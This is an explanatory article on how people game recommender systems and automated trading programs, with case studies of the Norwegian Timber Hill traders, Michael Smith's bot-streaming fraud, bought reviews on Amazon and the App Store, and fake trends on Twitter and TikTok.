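# Gaming of recommendation and automated trading systems

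## What does it mean to game a recommendation or trading system?

Gaming a recommendation or trading system means changing the inputs it accepts, without breaking into it, so that it produces an outcome its operator did not intend. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will click, watch or buy. A trading algorithm is software that decides on or places market orders without a human approving each one. Both act on signals, which are inputs such as reviews, streams or orders that the system treats as evidence of quality, demand or price. People send false signals for profit or influence. Their schemes are relevant to the wider question in artificial intelligence of how easily an unusual input can make software fitted to data produce a bad output.

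Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders, working independently, noticed that the broker Timber Hill's share-trading program changed its prices after every trade, however small. They bought a few shares at a time to push the prices up, then sold their shares back to the program at a profit. The Supreme Court of Norway's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) puts their gross gains at 243,000 and 156,442 kroner. The court acquitted both men of market manipulation. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby and gives the vote as three to two.

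Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, used thousands of fake accounts to play them, and collected the royalties. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On 6 October a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and he must pay back almost $8.1 million, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026).

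### How a recommender system works

A large platform cannot score every item for every user, so it works in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommender models, gives the usual order as candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. Candidate generation cuts billions of items down to a small set. A common method represents each user and item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar things lie close together. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System* (2025) describes the system as retrieving every item *i* whose embedding *f_i* has a similarity to the user's embedding *f_u* above a threshold τ. This step is fast but rough, and slower models then sort the results more precisely.

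X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, describes the rest of the process in notes to the published code of its "For You" feed. The software gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds others that a similarity search finds elsewhere on the platform. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A neural network then looks at what the user has liked, replied to and shared, and predicts the probability of fifteen possible actions on each remaining post, from a like to a report of abuse. A weighted sum turns the predictions into one number:

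score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The software makes a correction to stop one author from filling the feed, then sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

In a made-up example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Post A has predicted probabilities of 0.10 for a like, 0.01 for a reply and 0.001 for a report, so its score is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.10. Post B has probabilities of 0.15, 0.005 and 0.002, so its score is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 0. A ranks higher even though B is more likely to be liked. If paid accounts reply to B and similar posts until the model predicts a reply to B with probability 0.03, B's score rises to 0.25 and it overtakes A.

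Users can game a recommendation system because it learns from their behavior. The platform logs what users did with the items it showed them, and engineers use the log to train the next version of the model. Anyone who can open an account can add to the log, and a click by a paid stranger looks much like a click by an interested reader. Inauthentic engagement means likes, views, follows, comments or streams that bots or paid accounts produce to look like real interest. Planting false records so that they enter a model's training data is called data poisoning.

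The log also has large gaps. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026), a paper on choosing negative examples for recommender training, points out that nobody knows how a customer would have responded to a product the system never offered. The log holds little evidence about new or obscure items, so a small amount of false evidence has a large effect on them. For example, if each bought click also counts as a showing, 40 bought clicks raise the click rate of an item with 10 clicks in 200 showings from 5% to about 21%, but barely change the rate of an item with 10,000 clicks in 200,000 showings. Real users then see the higher-ranked item, some of them click on it, and their genuine clicks enter the log alongside the false ones.

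### How an electronic market works

Most stock exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders sorted by price. Each order states a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. The book below is for an imaginary share.

| Side | Price (kroner) | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 50.30 | 800 |
| Sell | 50.20 | 500 |
| Sell | 50.10 | 200 |
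| Buy | 49.90 | 300 |
| Buy | 49.80 | 600 |
| Buy | 49.70 | 400 |

Someone who wants 300 shares at once buys the 200 on offer at 50.10 and another 100 at 50.20. The purchase raises the lowest asking price to 50.20. When a share has few waiting orders, a small purchase is enough to move its price.

A market maker is a firm that keeps orders on both sides of the book and earns the difference between them, the spread. Buying 100 shares at 49.90 and selling them at 50.10 brings in 20 kroner. A run of purchases may come from traders who know that good news is on its way, and a market maker that keeps selling to them at the old price will lose money. It therefore raises both its buying and its selling price after a sale. This precaution is sensible, but it also lets outsiders move the price. Timber Hill's program raised its prices even when a buyer took only a fraction of the shares on offer, and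 the Supreme Court of Norway blamed the weakness mainly on that programming.

Trading algorithms use the price, size and direction of recent trades, the best prices in the order book and the quantities waiting behind them. Some also process news. A simple measure of the waiting quantities is the imbalance (B − S) / (B + S), where B is the total number of shares in buy orders and S is the total in sell orders. In the table, B is 1,300 and S is 1,500, so the imbalance is about −0.07, which indicates slightly more selling than buying. A single new buy order for 2,000 shares at 49.70 raises it to +0.375. No shares have traded, and the trader who placed the order can cancel it before the price falls to 49.70. Meanwhile, an algorithm that buys when the imbalance is high has acted on false demand.

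Spoofing is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to give a false picture of supply or demand. Layering is spoofing with several orders at successive price levels. European Union law covers a wide range of such conduct. Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a penalty decision by Norway's financial regulator, cites the rule that orders can amount to manipulation if they make it harder for others to identify the genuine orders in the system. Misleading the market with completed trades costs more than doing so with orders, because trades put money at risk. The two day traders used real trades and occasionally lost money on them.

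### Gaming, intrusion and malfunction

An intruder obtains access that the operator has not granted. In December 2012 the Supreme Court of Norway (2012) set a prison term of one year and ten months for helping to break into an internet bank and drain its customers' accounts. Larsen and Veiby, by contrast, sent orders that any customer of their online brokers could have sent. Smith's case partly resembles intrusion, since he registered accounts under false names and lied to get the debit cards that paid for them. But his bots played tracks on the streaming services as a subscriber would.

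A system can malfunction without an adversary. The flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices fell very fast and largely recovered within minutes, may be an example. The Financial Times' *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing* (2012) attributes the plunge to a single algorithm. If that is the whole story, nobody had to mislead the program for it to do damage. A malfunction becomes an opening for gaming if a trader spots the fault and places orders to exploit it. Timber Hill's design flaw existed before either of the day traders found it.

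The definition applies whether or not the conduct is wrong or illegal. Smith is going to prison and the day traders are not, but the definition covers both. It also covers social media users who click on posts they believe a platform is suppressing, hoping the feed will show those posts to more people.

### Fixed rules and learned systems

A rule-based system follows instructions that somebody wrote by hand. A learned system's behaviour is fitted to data, and often nobody can state the rule it follows. A case of gaming can prove different things about AI depending on which kind of system was gamed.

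Timber Hill's program ran on fixed rules, as shown by the judgment, which describes a pre-programmed pattern of trading. The traders' own experience is weaker evidence. Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." Traders can work out a fixed rule this way, but they might also work out a learned model that its owner leaves unchanged for some months.

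The case therefore exposes a programmer's failure to make the response depend on the size of the trade, and it is little evidence of what a learned system would have done in the same position. Such a system might have learned from past data that tiny trades carry little information, or it might have learned the same flaw from data recorded before anyone had tried to exploit it. Justice Tønder, one of the two dissenting judges, remarked that a human trader would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program's error persisted until the people responsible for it found out. His point applies to unattended software in general, learned or not.

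Smith's main target was even simpler, a calculation that divides royalties by share of streams. According to the indictment in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), rights organisations and platforms divide a pool of royalties this way. The fraud detection that Smith had to evade may well have included learned models, but the indictment does not describe how it worked, so his success against it is not evidence either way.

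Real systems often mix the two kinds. X claims to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its feed, but the published design still applies fixed filters and combines the learned predictions in a weighted sum. A manipulator who gets a post past the age filter, for example, is gaming a fixed rule.

Gaming a learned model can produce a bad outcome even when the model is not brittle. An adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a model give a wrong output, is good evidence of brittleness. So is poisoning, if a few false records are enough to change the result. But suppose a seller pays ten thousand people to click on a product, and the model correctly predicts many clicks. The operator made the mistake by treating clicks as a measure of interest, and a hand-written popularity count would have gone wrong in the same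 way.

### Where the evidence comes from

Court findings are the most reliable account of what happened. In the Norwegian case, the defendants limited their first appeal to questions of law, so the facts were no longer in dispute when the case reached the higher courts. An indictment is less reliable because it sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove. In Smith's indictment, prosecutors alleged more than $10 million in royalties, but the forfeiture after his guilty plea was $8,091,843.64, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* (2026).

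Companies choose what to disclose. X's feed code is unusually open, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised monthly releases. But the trained model released with the May 2026 version is a miniature, so outsiders can study the feed's design more easily than its live behaviour.

Researchers running an experiment know whether their target was learned, because they built or chose it, but their test conditions differ from those of a live platform. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) included only papers with at least one author from industry, because academics alone rarely get the chance to build production-grade systems. *AgentX* (2026) took recommender designs that had done well on public datasets and tested them on production data with millions of users and billions of interactions. The best designs still ranked highest, but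 others changed rank, and the paper calls the two kinds of evidence "correlated but not equivalent". Neither paper is about attacks, but the same caution applies to them, so an attack's success rate on a public dataset is a poor estimate of its success on a live platform.

These sources are all biased towards schemes that somebody noticed. The Oslo stock exchange caught the day traders because their trading pattern repeatedly set off automatic alarms. *Robotsaken* (Falkenberg Kjøde, 2010), a set of slides on the case from a seminar for securities firms, reports that the exchange examined well over a hundred instances; the charges covered 72. Larsen told the Financial Times that the trouble began when he was "bored in Florida" and placed some larger trades. A trader who had the same idea but placed smaller orders and stopped after a week would probably not appear in any judgment.

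Detection does not always lead to prosecution. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed 8m* quotes a statement from the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some US streaming royalties, saying that it identified Smith's fraud early. The indictment alleges that a distribution company confronted him about suspicious streams as early as 2018, six years before he was charged. Complete Music Update's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* notes that there have been relatively few criminal proceedings against such fraudsters, and mentions one other conviction, in Denmark in 2024.

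So the public record overrepresents schemes that were large, persistent and repetitive. It misses profitable schemes that stayed secret and cheap attempts that failed and went unreported. Research is also skewed, because successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones. A well-documented case can show that a method worked against a particular system, but even many such cases cannot give a success rate, because nobody has counted the attempts.

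The bias may also differ between fixed rules and learned systems. People tend to exploit a fixed rule by repeating the same trick, which creates a pattern that a surveillance system can detect and a court can follow. Manipulation of a learned ranking may leave only unclear evidence spread across millions of log entries, and the operator may never learn why an item rose. A shortage of court cases about learned systems would therefore be weak evidence that they are hard to game.

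## How do fake reviews, purchases and streams pay off?

Online shops tend to show products with high ratings and strong sales to more people, so a seller who can fake either one may gain real customers. On Amazon, a single transaction can fake both. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) describe sellers who advertise in private online groups, many of them on Facebook, for people willing to buy a product and praise it in return for compensation, usually a refund. The recruit orders the product at the normal price and posts a five-star review. The seller then returns the money outside Amazon, so Amazon's records still show a completed sale and a review from a customer who paid.

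A review bought this way costs less than the refund, because the seller gets most of the purchase price from Amazon. Suppose a product sells for $20 and costs $5 to make and deliver, and Amazon takes a 15% fee. The seller receives $17 from Amazon and refunds the buyer $20, so the review costs $8, made up of $3 in fees and $5 in goods. An ordinary sale earns a profit of $12. Ten reviews cost $80, which the profit from seven extra sales would cover.

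### What happened to sales and ratings on Amazon

He and colleagues sent research assistants into the groups to record which products sellers were promoting and for how long. They identified roughly 1,500 products and tracked each one's reviews, rating, price, advertising and sales rank, which is its position in Amazon's list of products ordered by sales.

*The Market for Fake Reviews*, a paper published in 2022, reports that sellers bought reviews for a wide range of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Ratings and review numbers rose during a campaign, but the gain disappeared after about a month. Once the sellers stopped buying, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products. Presumably many genuine customers had trusted the fake reviews and were disappointed. This counts against the theory that sellers of good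 but unknown products buy a few reviews to get noticed, and that honest customers then confirm the rating.

The researchers concluded that manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales. Sellers may also cut prices or buy advertisements in the same week as a review campaign, so the researchers isolated the effect of the reviews by using a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy, whose timing the sellers did not control.

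The effect could have come about in two ways. *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work* (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021) points out that Amazon's search ranking takes product ratings into account, so fake reviews may have moved products up the results. They may also have persuaded shoppers who would have seen the products anyway. The researchers observed Amazon from outside and could not tell whether its search ranking was a learned model or a fixed formula. The change in sales rank is not evidence that a learned system was brittle, because sales rank orders products by sales, and a refunded purchase is still a sale.

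The same reviewers seem to work for many sellers. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), a follow-up on Amazon, found that products with bought reviews cluster together in a network that links products by shared reviewers. The paper recommends ranking suspected products lower in search results instead of banning their sellers. If Amazon banned every seller it suspected, a seller could buy five-star reviews for a rival's product to get the rival banned.

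### Why a one-star review can help an app

The more obvious way to attack a rival is with bad reviews. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) cites CNN's app, which in 2018 received thousands of fake negative reviews meant to lower its rating and position in Apple's App Store. More recent research on the same store suggests that such attacks can backfire.

*Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) covers 58 million reviews of all 40,570 apps that reached the top 1,500 in China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple filtered out about 10% of those reviews. The researchers used a large language model to help separate manipulated reviews from those Apple had filtered for other reasons, and classified 86% of the filtered reviews, about 5 million, as manipulated. Any fake review that Apple missed counts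 as genuine in the study.

An app that is already gaining popularity may attract fake reviews and rise in the rankings at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether the reviews caused the rise. The methods in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* include instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from coincidence. Researchers find a factor that changes the number of fake reviews but does not affect the ranking in any other way, then measure how much the ranking changes with it. The estimate is reliable only if the factor has no other effect on the ranking.

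A doubling of an app's five-star fake reviews improved its ranking by 11.1%, or 82 places, within a week. A doubling of its one-star fakes improved it by 9.2%, or 68 places. (Both figures imply a typical starting position of about 740.)

Gu and colleagues suggest that customers recognised the fake negative reviews and disregarded them. The language of these reviews differed noticeably from that of genuine ones, while the fake positive reviews closely resembled genuine ones. The extra reviews still made the app more visible, which may have outweighed the bad ratings. This explanation about visibility is an inference, because the researchers did not have access to Apple's ranking software.

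The ranking may respond to the number of reviews as well as to the opinions in them. In a made-up example, an app's score is the number of reviews it received this week plus ten times its average rating. An app with 1,000 reviews averaging 4.5 stars, 40 of them from this week, scores 40 + 45 = 85. If a rival adds 20 one-star reviews, the average falls only to 4.43, because the old reviews far outnumber the new ones, but the weekly count rises to 60 and the score to about 104.

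A learned model could behave like this formula if, in its training data, people usually went on to download apps that had many new reviews. The study does not show which kind of system Apple used, so the finding is evidence of a badly chosen signal but provides little evidence about whether learned systems are especially fragile.

After about a month, the effect of fake reviews on ranking turned negative as Apple found and removed them, and the full correction took up to six months. Fake reviews had less effect on paid apps, non-game apps and apps from large, established developers. (One of the highlights at the top of the researchers' summary lists unknown developers in the less affected group, which contradicts the text below it.) A small developer who needs a high position only for the launch of a free game might still benefit overall.

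### Michael Smith's streaming scheme

Fake reviews usually make a seller money only if they attract real customers. Michael Smith used bots to play his own songs, which earned him royalties automatically without any real listeners. Most of the details below are allegations from the indictment, though many are based on Smith's own emails.

According to the US Department of Justice, Smith bought email addresses in bulk and used them to register subscribers under invented names. Registering them was slow, so he paid people in the United States and abroad to help. In May 2017 he told one of them to "make up names and addresses." He usually chose family plans, which cost less per user, and at times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He paid for them with debit cards from a company that issues cards for businesses' employees, claiming that the invented subscribers worked for him. He put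 more than $1.3 million of his royalties into the cards.

Smith rented cloud computers and ran software that kept songs playing in many browser tabs at once. The accounts connected through virtual private networks, which hide where a connection comes from, so that the services would not notice that one person was running them all.

In October 2017 he emailed himself an estimate of the income:

- 52 cloud accounts × 20 bot accounts = 1,040 bot accounts
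- 1,040 bot accounts × 636 songs a day = 661,440 streams a day
- 661,440 streams × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day
- $3,307.20 × 365 days = $1,207,128 a year

At that rate, each account starts a new song about every two and a quarter minutes, day and night, and earns $3.18 a day, or about $95 a month. An individual subscription in the United States cost about $10 a month at the time. The scheme was profitable because subscribers pay a flat fee but streaming services distribute the money according to the number of plays, so a bot that plays songs nonstop can earn its owner far more than its subscription costs.

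Smith had difficulty finding enough songs. If 661,440 daily streams go to ten songs, each receives about 66,000 plays a day, which is conspicuous for an obscure musician, but across 100,000 songs each receives fewer than seven. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," Smith wrote in May 2019. He had tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material.

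In 2018 Smith began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company. Under an agreement dated February 2019, the company would supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, and Smith would pay it $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The chief executive described the product to him as "not 'music,' it's 'instant music'". The files arrived with random strings of letters and numbers for names, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artists, such as the song "Zygotic Washstands" and the performer "Calorie Event".

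By June 2019 Smith was reporting 88 million total streams and about $110,000 a month. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019. That is about 0.3 cents a stream, less than he had assumed in 2017. If he had 400,000 songs by then, to take an illustrative figure, each would have averaged about 10,000 plays, or roughly five a day over the five years.

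In April 2023, Smith's bots played his songs 80.9 million times through family plans on YouTube Music, according to the sentencing announcement quoted in NDTV's *10,000 Bot Accounts, AI Songs*. That is about 2.7 million false streams a day on one type of plan at one service, four times the daily total in his 2017 estimate. Taylor Swift's entire catalogue received 9.3 million plays through family plans that month. These figures exclude other kinds of account, so they do not show that Smith had more streams than Swift overall.

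Several companies caught Smith. In March 2018 a distributor told him that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse. In October of that year, it planned to remove all his releases after several complaints from streaming services. One of the services reported him to another distributor in March 2019, and the Mechanical Licensing Collective stopped paying him royalties in the spring of 2023. Smith denied everything each time, and one of his representatives told the collective that "Mike is the 'human' author!"

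### Who paid for the false streams

Smith's royalties came out of other musicians' earnings, because a streaming service pays royalties from a limited pool, typically a set percentage of its revenue. Spotify, Apple Music and several other companies divide the pool by share of streams, known as the pro rata model, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

Suppose a music service has two artists and a monthly pool of $1,000. Someone then adds bots that play 25,000 songs, and the bots' subscriptions add $20 to the pool.

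| Recipient | Streams | Payment without bots | Payment with bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist A | 60,000 | $600 | $489.60 |
| Artist B | 40,000 | $400 | $326.40 |
| Bot owner | 25,000 | $0 | $204.00 |

Each artist has as many listeners as before, but a stream now pays about 0.82 cents instead of 1 cent. Together the artists lose $184, which equals the bot owner's profit after paying $20 for the subscription. The service pays out the same share of its revenue as before, so it does not bear the loss directly.

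On a real service, the loss is spread over so many artists that few could notice it in their own accounts. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* reports that Smith's lawyers asked for probation at his sentencing, arguing that the harm per artist was negligible. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, replied in a letter to the court that each false stream had "diluted the value of every legitimate stream" in the same accounting period. Both claims can be true, since very small losses to each artist add up to millions of dollars.

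### The plea and the sentence

Prosecutors had charged Smith with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. Under a plea agreement, he pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to the wire fraud conspiracy alone, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Prosecutors asked for at least 46 months, and the US Probation Office suggested 24. On 6 October, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.

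Smith told the court that he had created a "perverse business model" and betrayed the music community, according to MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about*. A Danish court had imposed the same prison term in the 2024 case.

### What Smith's software targets were

Smith exploited a fixed payment formula, which worked as designed on false numbers. He also evaded fraud filters for several years. His emails show that he expected the filters to react to too many plays of one song, but either a hand-written limit or a learned model could do that, so the emails don't show which kind of filter he evaded.

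The indictment does not allege that any service recommended Smith's songs to human listeners because of the bots. The scheme did not depend on recommendations, and spreading the plays so thinly was a poor way to get them, because a handful of plays a day does not make a song look popular. Showing that the bots increased recommendations would require records of what real listeners were offered before and after the false streams began, or an experiment comparing similar songs with and without bought streams.

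Spotify claims that its defences worked. It told Music Business Worldwide that Smith had earned only about $60,000 of the alleged $10 million from its service, or 0.6%, although Spotify usually accounts for about half of all streams. It credited a mixture of automated and manual checks. The gap suggests that some services stopped him better than others. But Smith could choose where to send his bots and may have moved them elsewhere after an early failure, so the 0.6% does not measure how many false streams Spotify would catch from someone who kept trying.

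### How many streams are fraudulent?

In January 2026 the French streaming service Deezer reported that 8% of all streams on its platform in 2025 were fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. For AI-generated tracks the share was up to 85%. By 20 April these tracks made up more than 44% of daily uploads, or over two million a month, but only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. Deezer still classed about 85% of those streams as fraudulent and did not pay royalties on them.

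These percentages suggest that most false plays go to music that isn't AI-generated, unlike those in Smith's scheme. If AI tracks receive at most 3% of streams and 85% of those are false, false plays of AI tracks make up at most about 2.6% of all streams, less than a third of the 8% that Deezer considers fraudulent.

Apple Music identified 2 billion fraudulent streams in 2025 and withheld the royalties, according to the artist manager Pye (2026) in *Apple Music Has Flagged 2B Fraudulent Streams*. Those royalties would be nearly $17 million, based on a law firm's royalty calculator. Apple also doubled its penalties, which now range from 10% to 50% on top of the lost royalties.

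All these figures count only what the companies' own detectors flagged, and the reports give no error rates for the detectors. Beatdapp, which sells fraud detection to the music industry, estimates that artists lose around $2 billion a year to streaming fraud, more than 100 times the value of the streams that Apple caught. Apple is only one service, and its figure leaves out any fraud it missed, but Beatdapp has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

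## How are social media feeds and trending lists manipulated?

Someone who wants the public to see a post concentrates false signals on it soon after it appears. Michael Smith, by contrast, spread his bots' plays across hundreds of thousands of songs so that none would stand out.

False signals have the most effect on new items, because ranking software has little data about them and many feeds favour recent posts. For example, a hypothetical feed could score each post by dividing its likes by the square of its age in hours. A post with 100 likes after two hours would score 25, and one with 900 likes after ten hours would score 9. A new post with 50 bought likes after one hour would score 50 and rank above both. The same 50 likes would add only half a point to the score of a ten-hour-old post.

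A learned model will also favour a post with many early likes if such posts in its training data usually went on to collect more. Manipulators can use bought accounts to fake those early likes. If the post does not interest the real people who then see it, a model that keeps updating will lower its prediction. The burst of likes may also influence those people directly. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulation of coordinated campaigns, includes "social heat" among the factors that determine whether a simulated user engages with a post.

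### What fake engagement costs and how long it lasts

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to see how social media platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the sixth round, which ran from September to November 2025. The team registered 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. They then ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement.

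The researchers put the cost at €252. They give the same total for a separate advertising test, so one of the figures may be a mistake, but their ten cryptocurrency payments to the sellers came to only about $230. On X, €10 bought 156,000 views.

The team checked the engagement again after four weeks and the accounts after five.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement removed |
|---|---|---|
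| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |

VKontakte, a Russian network, deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. The seven platforms removed an average of 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. The study's text and table disagree about TikTok.

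Sellers delivered about three-quarters of the orders within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. The researchers interpret the slower delivery as a sign of better detection. But if early likes helped a post spread in its first days, deleting them a month later would not undo the effect.

The experiment measured how easily a customer can buy fake engagement and how much of it survives, but not whether any of the posts reached more real people. View counts cannot show this because the team had also bought views. In the advertising test, €130 spent through purchased accounts brought 206,234 views and 200 likes, but the platform was paid to show the advert, so this result is not evidence of a ranking error.

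The results are therefore evidence about detection, not about whether the platforms' ranking models would have promoted the posts. TikTok told the researchers that its defences include machine-learning models, so these models were probably among the detectors that missed the purchases.

Newer bots may not need a burst, because they can reply to posts that already have an audience. In a section it contributed to the study, Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, described bots that post AI-written replies beneath the popular posts of journalists and influencers. Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 and classed 22% as inauthentic. That figure depends on the company's proprietary system.

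### Fake trends in Turkey

A trending list is easier to manipulate than a personal feed because it ranks phrases for a whole country, and a phrase can get onto it by appearing in many posts at once. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) documented how agencies in Turkey exploited the list on Twitter, now X.

An operator used hundreds of accounts or more to post the client's phrase at about the same time. Each post was padded with random dictionary words, such as one string that means "to organize milk frost deposit panel", to get past the spam filters. The operator deleted the posts a few minutes later. Twitter recalculated its trending list every five minutes from recent posts but did not check whether those posts still existed. In 71% of the cases that the researchers could time, all the attack posts in their sample had been deleted before the phrase began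 to trend.

Deleting the posts kept users who clicked on the trend from seeing the nonsense, and let the client be the first to post under it. It also hid the activity from the owners of hijacked accounts, some of whom had given their passwords to a service offering free followers. When the researchers signed up an account of their own, the operators used it to send 563 tweets in six months.

Elmas and colleagues searched a 1% sample of all tweets from June 2015 to September 2019. They found 32,895 attacked trends, counting a phrase once for each day it trended. About 108,000 accounts took part in the attacks. In the summer of 2019, attacked phrases made up about 47% of Turkey's daily top five trends. Most reached the list within about five minutes, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends.

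The researchers estimated that 95% of attacks got their phrase onto the list. This is probably too high, because their method could only detect attacks with at least four deleted nonsense tweets in the 1% sample, or roughly 400 in total. It would have missed smaller attempts, which were more likely to fail.

A place on the trending list did not guarantee public interest. An advert for a café attracted only bots. A slogan for a candidate in Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election caught on after popular users adopted it, and a slogan demanding that Syrians leave the country started a wide public argument. Fake posts led to real ones in those two cases, although some of the real users might have taken up the subject anyway.

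This account is based on the researchers' observations and on Twitter's acknowledgement in July 2019 that the attacks existed. Neither source shows whether Twitter calculated trends with a learned model or a fixed formula, but the weakness, a missing check for deleted posts, would have affected either one.

The researchers alerted Twitter again in June 2020, and the company promised to forward their report to the relevant team. The attacks were continuing in February 2021, according to an updated version of the paper. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes the same method and notes that operators used the same accounts for many attacks. X's published code for its "For You" feed is little help in judging whether the trends list still counts deleted posts.

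### TikTok and the Romanian presidential election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election. ANSA's *EU probes TikTok over Romanian presidential elections* (2024) describes him as a pro-Russian, far-right candidate. On 6 December, the constitutional court unanimously annulled the result. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) attributes the annulment partly to the Romanian intelligence services' findings about Russian influence operations. The government has since declassified those findings.

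The annulment does not establish how TikTok's software came to show Georgescu's videos to so many people, or who was responsible. Eleven days later, an AFP report in Fortune (2024) still called Russia's use of the platform an allegation.

The European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data about the election. On 17 December it opened formal proceedings over TikTok's duty to assess and reduce risks to elections under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms. WHBL, an American radio station, reported that the Commission would examine TikTok's recommender system, the risk that someone could manipulate it, and political advertising and paid content.

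A political candidate's videos can spread on TikTok in different ways. A campaign can pay for adverts or influencers' posts without manipulating the ranking software. Fake accounts can supply early likes and views, which would be gaming. The recommender can also promote the videos because many real people watch them to the end. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need TikTok's records of which accounts engaged with the videos first and how the recommendations changed afterwards.

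Opening proceedings against TikTok does not mean the European Commission has found that it broke the law. The case was still open after Romania voted again in May 2025, according to a Commission reply quoted in Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*. The Commission has reached preliminary findings against TikTok on matters other than whether anyone manipulated its recommender in Romania. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covers features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and its *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) covers the safety of minors' accounts.

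### Simulated trends in music marketing

Some music marketers reportedly fake trends by running networks of accounts themselves. The musician and writer Eliza McLamb described the practice in "Fake Fans", a late March 2026 article about an agency called Chaotic Good Projects. Vulture followed with an investigation by Lane Brown. askjupiter, in *The Feed is Fake! Now What?!*, a blog post that discusses both articles, says the agency sells "trend simulations" and "narrative campaigns". Dummy accounts post many videos featuring a client's song, sometimes thousands for one track, in the hope that real users will copy them.

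People can buy likes to make a single post look popular. They can also simulate a trend with videos that use the same song, so that many people seem to have chosen it independently. These videos can attract genuine views, so a platform that searches only for fake likes may find nothing to remove.

The blog relies on the two articles and the agencies' own boasts, and it quotes no reply from Chaotic Good Projects, so its account is an allegation. An agency that sells viral success also has a reason to exaggerate its influence. Some of the songs might have become popular without the dummy accounts, and the blog does not compare them with similar songs that had no such help. It also does not identify which part of TikTok's or Instagram's software responded to the videos, if any did.

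### When ordinary users coordinate

Ordinary users sometimes organise in public to change what other people see. On TikTok, readers have urged one another to interact with books by marginalised authors because they believe the platform suppresses these authors. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided engaging with it, to influence other people's feeds.

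Their mathematical model explains how such a campaign could work. It represents ratings as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The recommender keeps only the patterns in the table whose strength, measured by a number called a singular value, is above a limit, α.

Suppose 100 people rate a popular book 1, four other people rate a niche book 1, and all other ratings are 0. In this simple table, each group's singular value is the square root of its size, which gives 10 and 2. If the recommender drops patterns with singular values below a limit α of 3, it loses the niche pattern and offers the four readers the popular book. Now suppose 40 of the 100 also rate the niche book 0.8, although they have no interest in it. The second singular value rises to about 4.2, above the limit, and the four readers are offered the book they want. The 40 are still offered the popular book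 because they rated it higher.

Under the model's conditions, the campaign improves some people's recommendations and makes nobody's worse. It can also benefit the platform, since the extra ratings count as engagement.

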